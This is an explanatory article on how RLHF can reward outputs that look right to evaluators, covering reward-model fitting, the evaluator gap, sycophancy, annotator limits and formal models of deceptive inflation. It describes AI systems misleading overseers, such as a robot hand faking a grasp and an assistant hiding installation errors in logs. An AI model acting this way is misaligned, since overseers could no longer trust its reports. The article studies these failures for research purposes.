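# When AI is trained on what evaluators can detect: the gap between looking right and being right

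## Feedback training and the limits of the evaluator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgments of its output. People compare outputs, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the system towards outputs that this model scores highly. Companies use the method to turn language models, which on their own only continue a text, into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The evaluator is the person or AI system whose judgment supplies the training signal. Evaluators make mistakes, and an incorrect output that looks right to them earns the same reward as a correct one.

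In an early case from 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind tested an algorithm that learned tasks from a person's choices between short video clips. One task was to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand. Instead of closing on the object, the hand hovered in front of it, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The evaluator approved of clips in which the hand appeared to hold the object, and training made such clips more common. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes this as a policy tricking the evaluators, though nothing in the set-up required an intention to trick anyone. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The post presents the case as an illustration and does not report how often it happened.

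### From a choice to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues behind that post, tries to reduce how much human feedback reinforcement learning needs. Reinforcement learning improves a policy (the rule by which a system picks its actions) by trial and error over hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to score all of it would be too expensive. The researchers instead asked people about a small sample and trained a model to predict their judgments of the rest. Each contractor read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds on the average pair. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. About 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, were enough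 to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the version for language models. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers that people have written. Then:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. An annotator picks the better one.
3. A reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, learns scores that fit many such choices.
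4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher.

One of their examples shows how little information a single preference label contains. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer, which is more accurate, longer, and more polite. The label does not record which of these qualities led to the choice, so the reward model has to learn that from other comparisons.

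The step from choices to scores uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_0$ are two answers to one prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. It predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time with a lead of 1, and 95% with a lead of 3. To fit the reward model, the developers start with the evaluators' choices and look for the scores that would have made those choices most probable.

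The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves every predicted choice the same, so comparisons can establish only relative quality. When both answers are wrong, the evaluator may still pick the more convincing one, and the reward model then learns to score it higher.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are random and that their probability falls toward zero as the difference in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which caps the predicted agreement at 95%. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but biases that evaluators share do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", a preference for fluent wrong answers, among the common sources of error in preference data. If evaluators have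 that bias, the scores that best fit their choices reward fluency.

The fitted reward can rank two kinds of output in the wrong order even when evaluators choose sincerely. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives a hypothetical example with two types of action. Evaluators always see that type A is worth 1. They see that type B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook it and score it 0 in the other 60%. Type A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward ranks it higher. Yet type B is worth 4 on average even if every overlooked case really was worthless.

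In the last step the policy $\pi$ trains towards

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the policy's answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model as it stood before this stage. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that starting point, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Liu and colleagues explain the penalty as a guard against policies that drift away and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. It restrains good changes and bad ones alike, since it measures distance and takes no account of truth. A lower $\tau$ means more optimisation pressure, that is, a stronger push towards whatever scores well.

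Reinforcement learning from AI feedback keeps this structure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that it replaces the human annotators with AI judges, which in constitutional training work from written principles.

### Three rewards and two gaps

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The true reward, $R^*$, is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. Measuring it usually takes experts with no time limit, which costs too much for training at scale. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the judgment that people give in practice, typically working alone and under a time limit. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is a cheap automatic score that stands in for the human reward, usually the output of a reward model. For the robot hand, the true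 reward depends on whether the hand is holding the object, the human reward depends on whether it seems to be to someone watching the clip, and the training reward is the number that the fitted model assigns.

The distance between the score in training and the truth then splits into two parts:

$$R^{\text{train}} - R^* = \big(R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}}\big) + \big(R^{\text{human}} - R^*\big)$$

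The first bracket is reward-model error, which is how far the model's prediction differs from the evaluators' judgment. The second is the evaluator gap, which is how far that judgment differs from the output's actual quality. It is positive when an output looks better than it is. The subtraction assumes a common scale, which comparisons alone do not provide, but the same split applies to rankings. Wang and colleagues' "proxy gap" is the left-hand side with its sign reversed, so it combines the two errors.

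The two errors need different remedies. A reward model that predicted the evaluators perfectly would bring the first bracket to zero but leave the second unchanged. It would have scored the hovering robot hand as highly as the evaluators did. More comparisons and a larger reward model help to predict people's judgments, but they don't correct those judgments when they are mistaken.

Some well-known experiments measure only the first bracket. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) saved the expense of human labels by using a large "gold" reward model instead and training smaller reward models to imitate it. The gold model's score counts as the truth by definition, so no evaluator gap can arise. The researchers name this as the main limitation of their work and give the robot hand as an example of what it leaves out.

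Routine testing has a similar weakness. Developers can test how well a reward model predicts human choices held back from training, or they can train a policy on it and ask people to rate the results. Casper and colleagues point out that the second test relies on human approval again, so training and testing tend to fail together. Both tests can give good results while the evaluator gap grows.

The human reward is also less definite than the notation suggests. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77%, among annotators and between annotators and researchers, in three prominent RLHF projects. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators' responses express no real opinion. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6%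 of prompts. Whether anyone is wrong in such cases depends on what the judgment is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes several purposes, one of which is to provide evidence about some fact. The evaluator gap is clearest when judgments serve that purpose. A person can be wrong about whether a hand holds a ball, but it is much less obvious what it would mean to be wrong about how warm a reply should be.

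### Goodhart's law and sycophancy

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues trace this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and many of the ideas behind it to earlier work, including Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary management. The law has several variants, but the basic mechanism is selection. Among ordinary answers, the better ones usually get more approval, which is why approval is worth measuring. Training then favours whatever raises approval. That includes quality, but also length, assurance and a tidy layout, which may be easier to produce. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its training reward this way without achieving what the developers wanted.

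Sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is false, fits the pattern closely, because an answer that repeats a false belief looks correct to someone who holds it. However, Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that models also show sycophancy before any RLHF, that RLHF can amplify it in some cases, and that it was unclear how much RLHF contributed.

Companies also use human ratings to reduce sycophancy. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article that draws on leaked documents, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors read a user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several replies, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. A contractor has less stake than the user in whether a reply agrees with the user, which presumably helps, but it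 helps less when the contractor shares the user's false belief or cannot check it.

### Expertise, attention, time and observation

Contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, who rated answers from Google's Gemini, could at first skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying a TechCrunch report from December 2024, says new guidance then told them not to skip prompts outside their field. Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. The contractors may therefore have rated answers they did not understand, but it is unclear what any model learned from their ratings.

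AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work in their fields consists of. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the people who do this work, links the spending to a worry within the industry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable.

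Experts do not always agree, though. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) covers expert ratings of AI replies about mental health. On one criterion, boundaries, the intraclass correlation was 0.087, which means that roughly 9% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the replies and the rest came from the raters and noise. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage. A reward model trained on labels like these learns a good deal about the raters.

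People can fail to pay attention even when the text is short and in front of them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify each choice on a second page. Four times per person, that page secretly showed the rejected response, labeled as their choice. People caught the swap in 9% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 caught none of their four. Nine of those 39 described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have suspected it without saying so at the time. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer with Venus, the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which stated that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

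Wu's test differs from ordinary rating, where nobody swaps the responses and the recorded choice is the one the person made. The 91% figure is therefore not an error rate for labels, but it does suggest that many choices had little basis. Careless labels are also hard to detect afterwards. When Wu randomly flipped 10% of the labels in a standard dataset, the accuracy of the resulting reward model fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

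Casper and colleagues observed that paying evaluators per example gives them a reason to cut corners, and that knowledge workers were increasingly handing their tasks to chatbots. Three years later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for doing this.

Even a knowledgeable and careful evaluator can run out of time. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post that excerpts a Guardian investigation, includes the account of a Gemini rater whose timer was cut from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. Reading 500 words takes perhaps two minutes, and checking one doubtful citation can take longer. A shorter timer therefore probably reduces checking first, so raters are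 more likely to miss errors that only checking would expose. The contractors of 2017 could manage with a few seconds per pair of clips because each clip lasted only a second or two and there was nothing to look up.

In the robot hand example, the evaluator was limited by what they could observe. Casper and colleagues write $x$ for what the system produced and $v(x)$ for what a person sees of it, and the person's feedback can depend only on $v(x)$. A hand holding the ball and a hand hovering in front of it look nearly the same in the image, so an evaluator would score them the same regardless of their knowledge, care or time. Training therefore doesn't favour the real grasp, which is presumably harder to learn. Similarly, someone who reads only an assistant's closing message can't tell whether it describes the earlier work accurately.

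### Which limits RLHF can repair

Casper and colleagues divided the problems of RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones. Better practice within RLHF could deal with a tractable problem, while overcoming a fundamental one would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Four of their entries concern the limits above:

| Problem | Category (2023) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes from limited time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks reduce them, though never to zero |
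| Partial observation | Tractable | Developers can show evaluators everything the policy observes, though perhaps not in a form that is easy to follow |
| Tasks too difficult for people to judge | Fundamental | Human intelligence has limits, and people cannot properly judge superhuman work on complex tasks |
| Evaluators whom a model can mislead | Fundamental | People stay fallible, especially when training pushes a policy towards their errors |

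Only some gaps in evaluators' expertise are tractable. A company can replace a rater who does not know chemistry with one who does, and the survey counts the selection and training of evaluators as tractable. But hiring cannot fill the gap when no human understands the material.

The first and last rows are also more closely related than their labels suggest. Quality checks remove the mistakes that somebody notices. The policy is then trained on a reward that still includes the rest, and these matter more as optimisation pressure increases. Casper and colleagues concede that the boundary is not sharp, and name the time-and-attention entry as a marginal case.

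This judgment dates from 2023 and mainly concerned language models such as the chatbots of the time. The label on partial observation has probably held up worst. An evaluator can be shown everything in a conversation of a few paragraphs. But when a model has worked for hours, searching, running programs and editing files, even a full record may be far more than anyone can read. Giving the evaluator that record turns a problem of observation into one of time and attention. Casper and colleagues partly anticipated this, remarking that a person who has all the information but too little time is in effect a partial observer.

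"Fundamental" is also a narrower term than it sounds, because it applies only to RLHF as a method. The survey advises avoiding RLHF where these problems are serious, or compensating for them with other safety measures. How much that rules out depends on what counts as RLHF. If a person judges a difficult answer with the help of another AI system, the feedback is still human in one sense, but part of the judgment comes from the AI.

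## Mathematical models of evaluators who see or notice only part

RLHF can train a system to look better than it is even when the evaluator is sensible, the supply of comparisons is unlimited and the reward model predicts the evaluator's choices perfectly. Two mathematical models show how this can happen, one with an evaluator who sees only part of what the system did, and the other with an evaluator who can see everything but notices only some of it.

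### Judging a quiet log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model partial observation. A system acts for a number of steps, and its surroundings pass through a sequence of states, $s$. The true return $G(s)$ is the total reward along that sequence, as the evaluator would count it with full knowledge. The evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, and several sequences can produce the same observation. So they form a belief $B(s' \mid o)$, the probability they give to the sequence $s'$ after seeing $o$. Their judgment is the average return under that belief:

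$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

Of Wen and colleagues' three rewards, $G$ is the true reward and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the human reward, so $G_{\text{obs}} - G$ is the evaluator gap. The evaluator in this model knows exactly what they want and averages over the possibilities correctly, but can't tell which one occurred.

The paper's running example is an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads the log file. The assistant can discard any error messages by adding a few characters to its command. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a successful installation leaves no error messages in the log and is worth 10. A failure that shows up in the log is worth 0. A hidden failure also leaves no error messages in the log, and is worth −2 because the user carries on without knowing that the program is missing.

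If the evaluator gives a quiet log an 80% chance of meaning success, they value it at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6. Discarding the error message therefore raises the apparent value of a failed installation from 0 to 7.6 but lowers its actual value from 0 to −2. More generally, an evaluator who gives a quiet log a chance $q$ of meaning success values it at $10q - 2(1-q) = 12q - 2$, which is above zero whenever $q$ exceeds 1/6. Hiding errors therefore raises the apparent value unless the evaluator is at least five-sixths sure that a quiet log conceals a failure, and few people are that suspicious of a log that shows no errors.

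In the paper's own version, a successful installation produces a success message, and no message means either that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried. A visible failure carries a penalty of 5 and a hidden one a penalty of $5 + r$, where $r$ is how much the evaluator minds the hiding. The assistant gains by hiding a failure whenever an evaluator who sees no message assigns a hidden failure a probability below $5/(5+r)$. For $r = 1$, this threshold is again five-sixths. The threshold falls as $r$ rises, and with $r = 20$ a probability above 20% is enough to deter hiding.

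### Why training maximises appearances

Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators choose between observations by the Bradley–Terry formula, with $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the score. The learning algorithm has the full sequences and fits a return to the choices as if the evaluator had seen them too. With unlimited comparisons, the frequency of each choice determines the exact difference between two values of $G_{\text{obs}}$, so the algorithm recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, apart from a constant that does not affect which policy is best.

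Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ in the paper. The developers wanted the policy that maximizes the average of $G$, written $J(\pi)$. The reward-model error is zero in this account, so the whole failure comes from the evaluator gap. The same result covers direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

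### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can be wrong in either direction. The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

In the invented example, the evaluator overestimates a hidden failure by 9.6 and underestimates a success by 2.4, since they can't be sure that it was one. If half of all installations succeed, the averages for two policies are:

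| | Leaves errors in the log | Hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| True average, $J$ | 5 | 4 |
| Apparent average, $J_{\text{obs}}$ | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Average overestimation | 0 | 4.8 |
| Average underestimation | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Lang and colleagues call this pattern deceptive inflation. A policy shows it, relative to a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher. The reference here is the truly best policy.

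A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower $J$. It corrects an unfairly low opinion but loses more by doing so than it gains. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan interviewed one of the paper's authors, who illustrated both patterns with childhood chores. A boy who sweeps the dirt under the couch inflates his parents' estimate of how clean the house is. A boy who carries his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working is overjustifying, because the cleaning takes longer and he keeps blocking the television.

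The paper's example of overjustification involves installing NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the installation logs only errors, but the assistant can ask for a long report, which the evaluator would rather not read. In one of the simulated settings, a success is worth 5, a success with a long report 4, a failure −1 and skipping the task 0, and half of all attempts succeed. Installing without the report is best, with an average value of 2. But suppose that when the evaluator sees no output, they believe there is a 10% chance that the installation succeeded and a 90% chance that the assistant skipped the task. The evaluator then values installing without the report at −0.25 on average, skipping at 0.5 and installing with the report at 1.5, so training selects the long report.

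If the same evaluator is 90% confident that silence means success, skipping the task looks worth 4.5, more than any attempt, because an attempt might produce a visible error. This excess trust trains the assistant never to install NumPy, whereas too much suspicion trains it to provide unwanted proof.

The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, that evaluators choose as described above, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. If that policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly optimal one.

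The proof is short. For every sequence, overestimation minus underestimation equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over what a policy does gives

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for the trained policy. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so it can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Given the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lower $J$, a rise in overestimation meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation meets that of overjustification.

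This argument barely depends on RLHF. Emmons told Filan that he expected the same trade-off wherever a process maximises how good people believe the outcome is, though he wanted to double-check the mathematics. Because the theorem is so general, it does not quantify the loss. It compares finished policies and does not describe how the gap changes with optimisation pressure.

Both labels are also broader than their names suggest. A system can be "deceptive" in this sense without intending to deceive or having a model of the evaluator. Emmons described the definition as one of trial and error, in which a system counts as deceptive if it stumbles on behaviour that leaves people with rosier beliefs and training reinforces that behaviour for that reason. The robot hand that hovered in front of its ball would meet this definition.

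"Overjustification" can also occur without any display, as in this variation on one of the paper's appendix examples. An assistant can run a fast command worth 10, but its log looks identical to that of a command that wipes the disk, worth −100. An evaluator who thinks the two equally likely values the log at −45. A slower command, worth 5, has an unmistakable log. Training selects the slower command, which meets the definition because a correctly valued action replaces a better one that the evaluator badly undervalued, though most people would see the choice as caution. Filan also pointed out that a system that works to keep people informed has some appeal, and Emmons agreed that overjustification is less a new danger than a drawback of being careful.

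If evaluators knew precisely which policy had produced each log and reasoned perfectly, their beliefs would be accurate and $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. In the installation example, a quiet log from an assistant that never hides errors proves that the installation succeeded, so evaluators would value that policy at 5 and the policy that always hides errors at 4. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. In practice, evaluators judge single logs without knowing which policy produced them, and the policy keeps changing during training.

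An evaluator who is accurate about logs in general would still not deter the assistant from hiding errors. Half of all installations succeed, so a quiet log means success at least half the time, however often the assistant hides errors. An accurate evaluator would therefore never reach the five-sixths suspicion needed to remove the advantage of hiding them. Evaluators would have to be more suspicious than the facts warrant. Emmons said that he and his colleagues had considered the possibility that evaluators choose their level of suspicion strategically for its effect on training.

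### When the evaluator's beliefs are enough to recover the truth

The algorithm goes wrong partly because it assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Developers can help correct this if they know how the evaluator reads each log. Emmons gave the simplest example, in which a faulty screen swaps red and blue. Developers who know about the swap can treat a stated preference for blue as a preference for red.

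It does not always help. In the installation example, let $S$ be the value of a success and $H$ the value of a hidden failure, with a visible failure fixed at 0. The developers know that the evaluator reads a quiet log as 80% likely to be a success and values it at 7.6:

$$0.8\,S + 0.2\,H = 7.6$$

The true values, $S = 10$ and $H = -2$, fit, but so do $S = 7$ and $H = 10$, which would make a hidden failure the best possible outcome. More comparisons between the same logs cannot distinguish the two pairs, because both predict exactly the same choices.

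Now suppose the evaluator also reads logs from an old computer, where they think a quiet log has only a 50% chance of being a success and so value it at 4. That adds a second equation, $0.5\,S + 0.5\,H = 4$, and only the true values of $S$ and $H$ satisfy both equations. The evaluator still can't tell a success from a hidden failure in any single log, but they now weigh the two outcomes in different proportions in different situations. If they had thought success was 80% likely on the old computer as well, the second equation would have repeated the first.

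Lang and colleagues state the general condition in linear algebra. Write the beliefs as a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ that turns the returns of sequences into the apparent values of observations. Its kernel, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains every change to the returns that leaves all the apparent values as they were. Only some changes are possible, because a return is a sum of rewards for individual states. If $\Gamma$ is the matrix that does this summing, the possible returns form its image, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$. The feedback then determines the true return, up to a constant, exactly when

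$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}$$

The paper calls anything else in that intersection ambiguity. It vanishes in the NumPy example, where the values of the other outcomes determine the uncertain ones. It remains in the paper's main installation example, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the feedback reveals only the average value of those two kinds of success. An algorithm could give an arbitrarily high value to success with error messages switched off, and the policy it trains would then switch them off every time.

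The researchers tested standard RLHF and a method that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs in four simulated settings. Standard RLHF never found the truly best policy, while the other method found it in three settings and failed in the fourth because of ambiguity. One of the three successes also involved ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. The evaluator was a formula, so the results check the algebra but provide no evidence about people.

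To use the method, developers would have to write down what a real evaluator believes after every possible observation. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the return, small errors in this belief matrix lead to only small errors in the inferred return. When the feedback is ambiguous, though, some of the returns that fit it lead to worse policies than simply maximising appearances would.

Another of the paper's counterexamples shows that the evaluator cannot fix the problem by answering differently either. A system chooses between actions A, B and C. C usually leads to the best outcome but occasionally leads to A's. B always leads to a worse outcome that looks the same as the best one. No pattern of answers leads the system to prefer C. If the evaluator favours the appearance of B's outcome, training selects B, because B produces that appearance every time. If they favour the appearance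 of A's outcome, training selects A.

### Seeing everything and misjudging it

Casper and colleagues remark that a hurried person is in effect a partial observer. This fits the model well, since $O(s)$ can be the part of the record that the person has time to read. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) adopts the model for AI agents on this basis, with evaluators who lack the time and capacity to assess everything an agent did. A gap in expertise fits the model less well, because someone who reads a whole program and misses a security flaw has still observed every line of it.

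Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to such people. They concede that nobody holds probabilities over complete sequences of states, so they model an evaluator who thinks in features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a vulnerability. Each piece of work has true feature strengths, and the evaluator's beliefs about them may be wrong even when they can see all of the work. The value of the work is the sum of its feature strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator cares about that feature. The feedback is the same sum calculated with the strengths the evaluator believes.

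When the evaluator's beliefs are varied enough, very little feedback is needed to infer their preferences. In one example, a child, Alice, rates four stories, and the developers know how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral instruction she perceives in each. Her ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 give four equations with four unknowns. Solving them shows that she dislikes rule-breaking (−2) and moral lessons (−1), and likes non-linear storytelling (2) and scariness (1).

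A second example, also with invented numbers, uses code. A valid program is worth 1, and a vulnerability subtracts 5. The evaluator gives 1 to a program whose vulnerability they did not notice. If they never notice a vulnerability in any program they rate, their ratings contain no information about how much they object to vulnerabilities, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as the true one. If they then rate just one program whose vulnerability they do notice, and give it −4, the developers can work out that the first program was also worth −4, although the evaluator gave it 1.

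That inference depends on knowing which flaws the evaluator noticed. Developers who assumed that the evaluator had seen the flaw in both programs would find the ratings contradictory. Developers who could list every vulnerability the evaluator missed would have little need for the evaluator to find them, although they might still need to learn how much people mind them. Lang and Forré accept that someone's beliefs cannot be described exactly. They prove that a broader description is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building one from the internal features of a large AI model, on the hypothesis that simple linear combinations of these features correspond to human concepts. The paper is theoretical and does not test the proposal.

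### Close calls and hidden differences

The evaluator in Lang and colleagues' model may have wrong beliefs, but always has a clear preference when they perceive a large difference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models evaluators whose preferences are weak because they did not look closely. It draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people ration their attention because it takes effort.

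It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of one choice divided by the chance of the other. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two scores, so a log-odds of 0 means an even split. Xing replaces this with

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the true difference, the one the evaluator would find after taking in everything relevant. The nonnegative multiplier $\beta$ is how much attention the evaluator gives this particular comparison. The default $\eta$ covers whatever sways the choice regardless of quality, such as the order of the answers or their format.

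Suppose there is no default and people prefer one answer 55% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.2. The true difference between the answers might be 0.2, with people paying full attention ($\beta = 1$), or 4, with people paying almost none ($\beta = 0.05$). Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A reward model treats both as near-ties, even though one answer in the hidden case may contain a serious error that few people noticed.

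If every comparison received the same attention, this would do little damage. All the scores would shrink by the same factor and keep their order. The damage comes from uneven attention, as an example with three answers shows. Their true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. There is no default, and $e$ is a small positive number:

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds in people's choices | Log-odds from fitted scores |
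|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | $e$ | $e$ | $-2e/3$ |
| A over C | 2 | $e/2$ | $e$ | $8e/3$ |
| B over C | 1 | $5e$ | $5e$ | $10e/3$ |

In every pair, most people choose the better answer. But no set of scores can match these log-odds. If A is $e$ above B, and B is $5e$ above C, then A should be $6e$ above C, and people's choices put it only $e$ above. The fit has to compromise. When each pair comes up equally often and $e$ is small, fitting the scores is approximately a least-squares problem. Fix C's score at 0 and let $x$ and $y$ be the scores of A and B. The fit minimises

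$$(x - y - e)^2 + (x - e)^2 + (y - 5e)^2$$

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives $2x - y = 2e$ and $2y - x = 4e$, so $x = 8e/3$ and $y = 10e/3$. B, the second-best answer, gets the highest score. The strong preference for B over C raises B's score, the weak preference for A over C keeps A's score low, and the direct comparison between A and B is too weak to correct the order. The reversal also occurs without the approximation. With $e = 0.4$, about 60% of people choose A over B, but the exact fit predicts 47%.

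The order also depends on how often the developers ask about each pair. Even with the same answers and the same people, the small-$e$ fit would rank A first again if A and B were compared more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

### Why more labels do not help

In this example, collecting more labels only makes the estimates of the three log-odds more precise. The fitted scores converge on the wrong order because the model forces the choices onto a single scale. Counting majorities would rank the three answers correctly. Some newer training methods learn from pairwise preferences without assuming a single scale.

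Those methods still cannot recover the true differences, because choices reveal only the total $\eta + \beta\Delta^*$. Xing proves that for any proposed true values and any levels of attention, some defaults would produce exactly the observed choices. Even if defaults are zero, any values that agree with the majorities will fit the choices, given suitable levels of attention. A bigger reward model does not resolve this ambiguity. Developers need outside information about what people were paying attention to.

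Defaults can also go completely undetected. If all evaluators mildly prefer a familiar format, the format adds to an answer's score, and their choices remain perfectly consistent with a single scale. Collecting more votes does not remove this bias, or any other that evaluators share.

More labels do help in a narrower case, where there is no default, the level of attention is known, and the only question is which of two answers is better. Even then low attention is expensive. For a small log-odds of $\beta\Delta^*$, the better answer wins about $\beta\Delta^*/4$ more often than half the time. The chance error in a share measured from $n$ labels is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The two are equal when

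$$n = \frac{4}{(\beta\Delta^*)^2}$$

so the number of labels grows with the inverse square of both attention and the true difference. Xing proves a lower bound of the same form, which no method of analysis can beat. For a true difference of 1 and an error rate of at most 5%, the bound is 4 labels at an attention of 1, about 324 at 0.1, and about 32,400 at 0.01. At zero attention no number is enough.

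This undercuts a common way of saving on labels, which is to collect more of them where evaluators split almost evenly, because a reward model usually has the most to learn from those comparisons. If evaluators split evenly because nobody noticed the difference, each further label is close to random, and paying one person to look ten times as carefully could be worth more than paying fifty people to glance.

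Response times might help tell the two cases apart. Xing reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The true difference was known because the experimenters had set the angles. The slope relating that difference to the log-odds of a correct choice varied sixfold between participants. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), and the response time carried more (0.035 bits). People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

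Slow answers in that task therefore tended to indicate close choices. Rating text may be different, because someone who skims two essays and misses an error in one could answer quickly and feel no doubt. A quick answer on an evenly split pair might then be a sign of a missed error, but an experiment with tilted bars cannot establish that.

### The Chatbot Arena votes

Xing's model predicts that uneven attention will generally leave choices that no single scale can reproduce. This can be tested with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Xing started with 57,477 comparisons among 64 models, dropped the 31% that ended in ties, and kept the pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes that formed one connected network. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

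The analysis splits the log-odds into a part that some set of scores could produce and a cyclic part that no scores could produce, like the mismatch of $5e$ among answers A, B and C. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares. Chance alone can produce a cyclic part, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a model in which a single scale holds exactly. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them.

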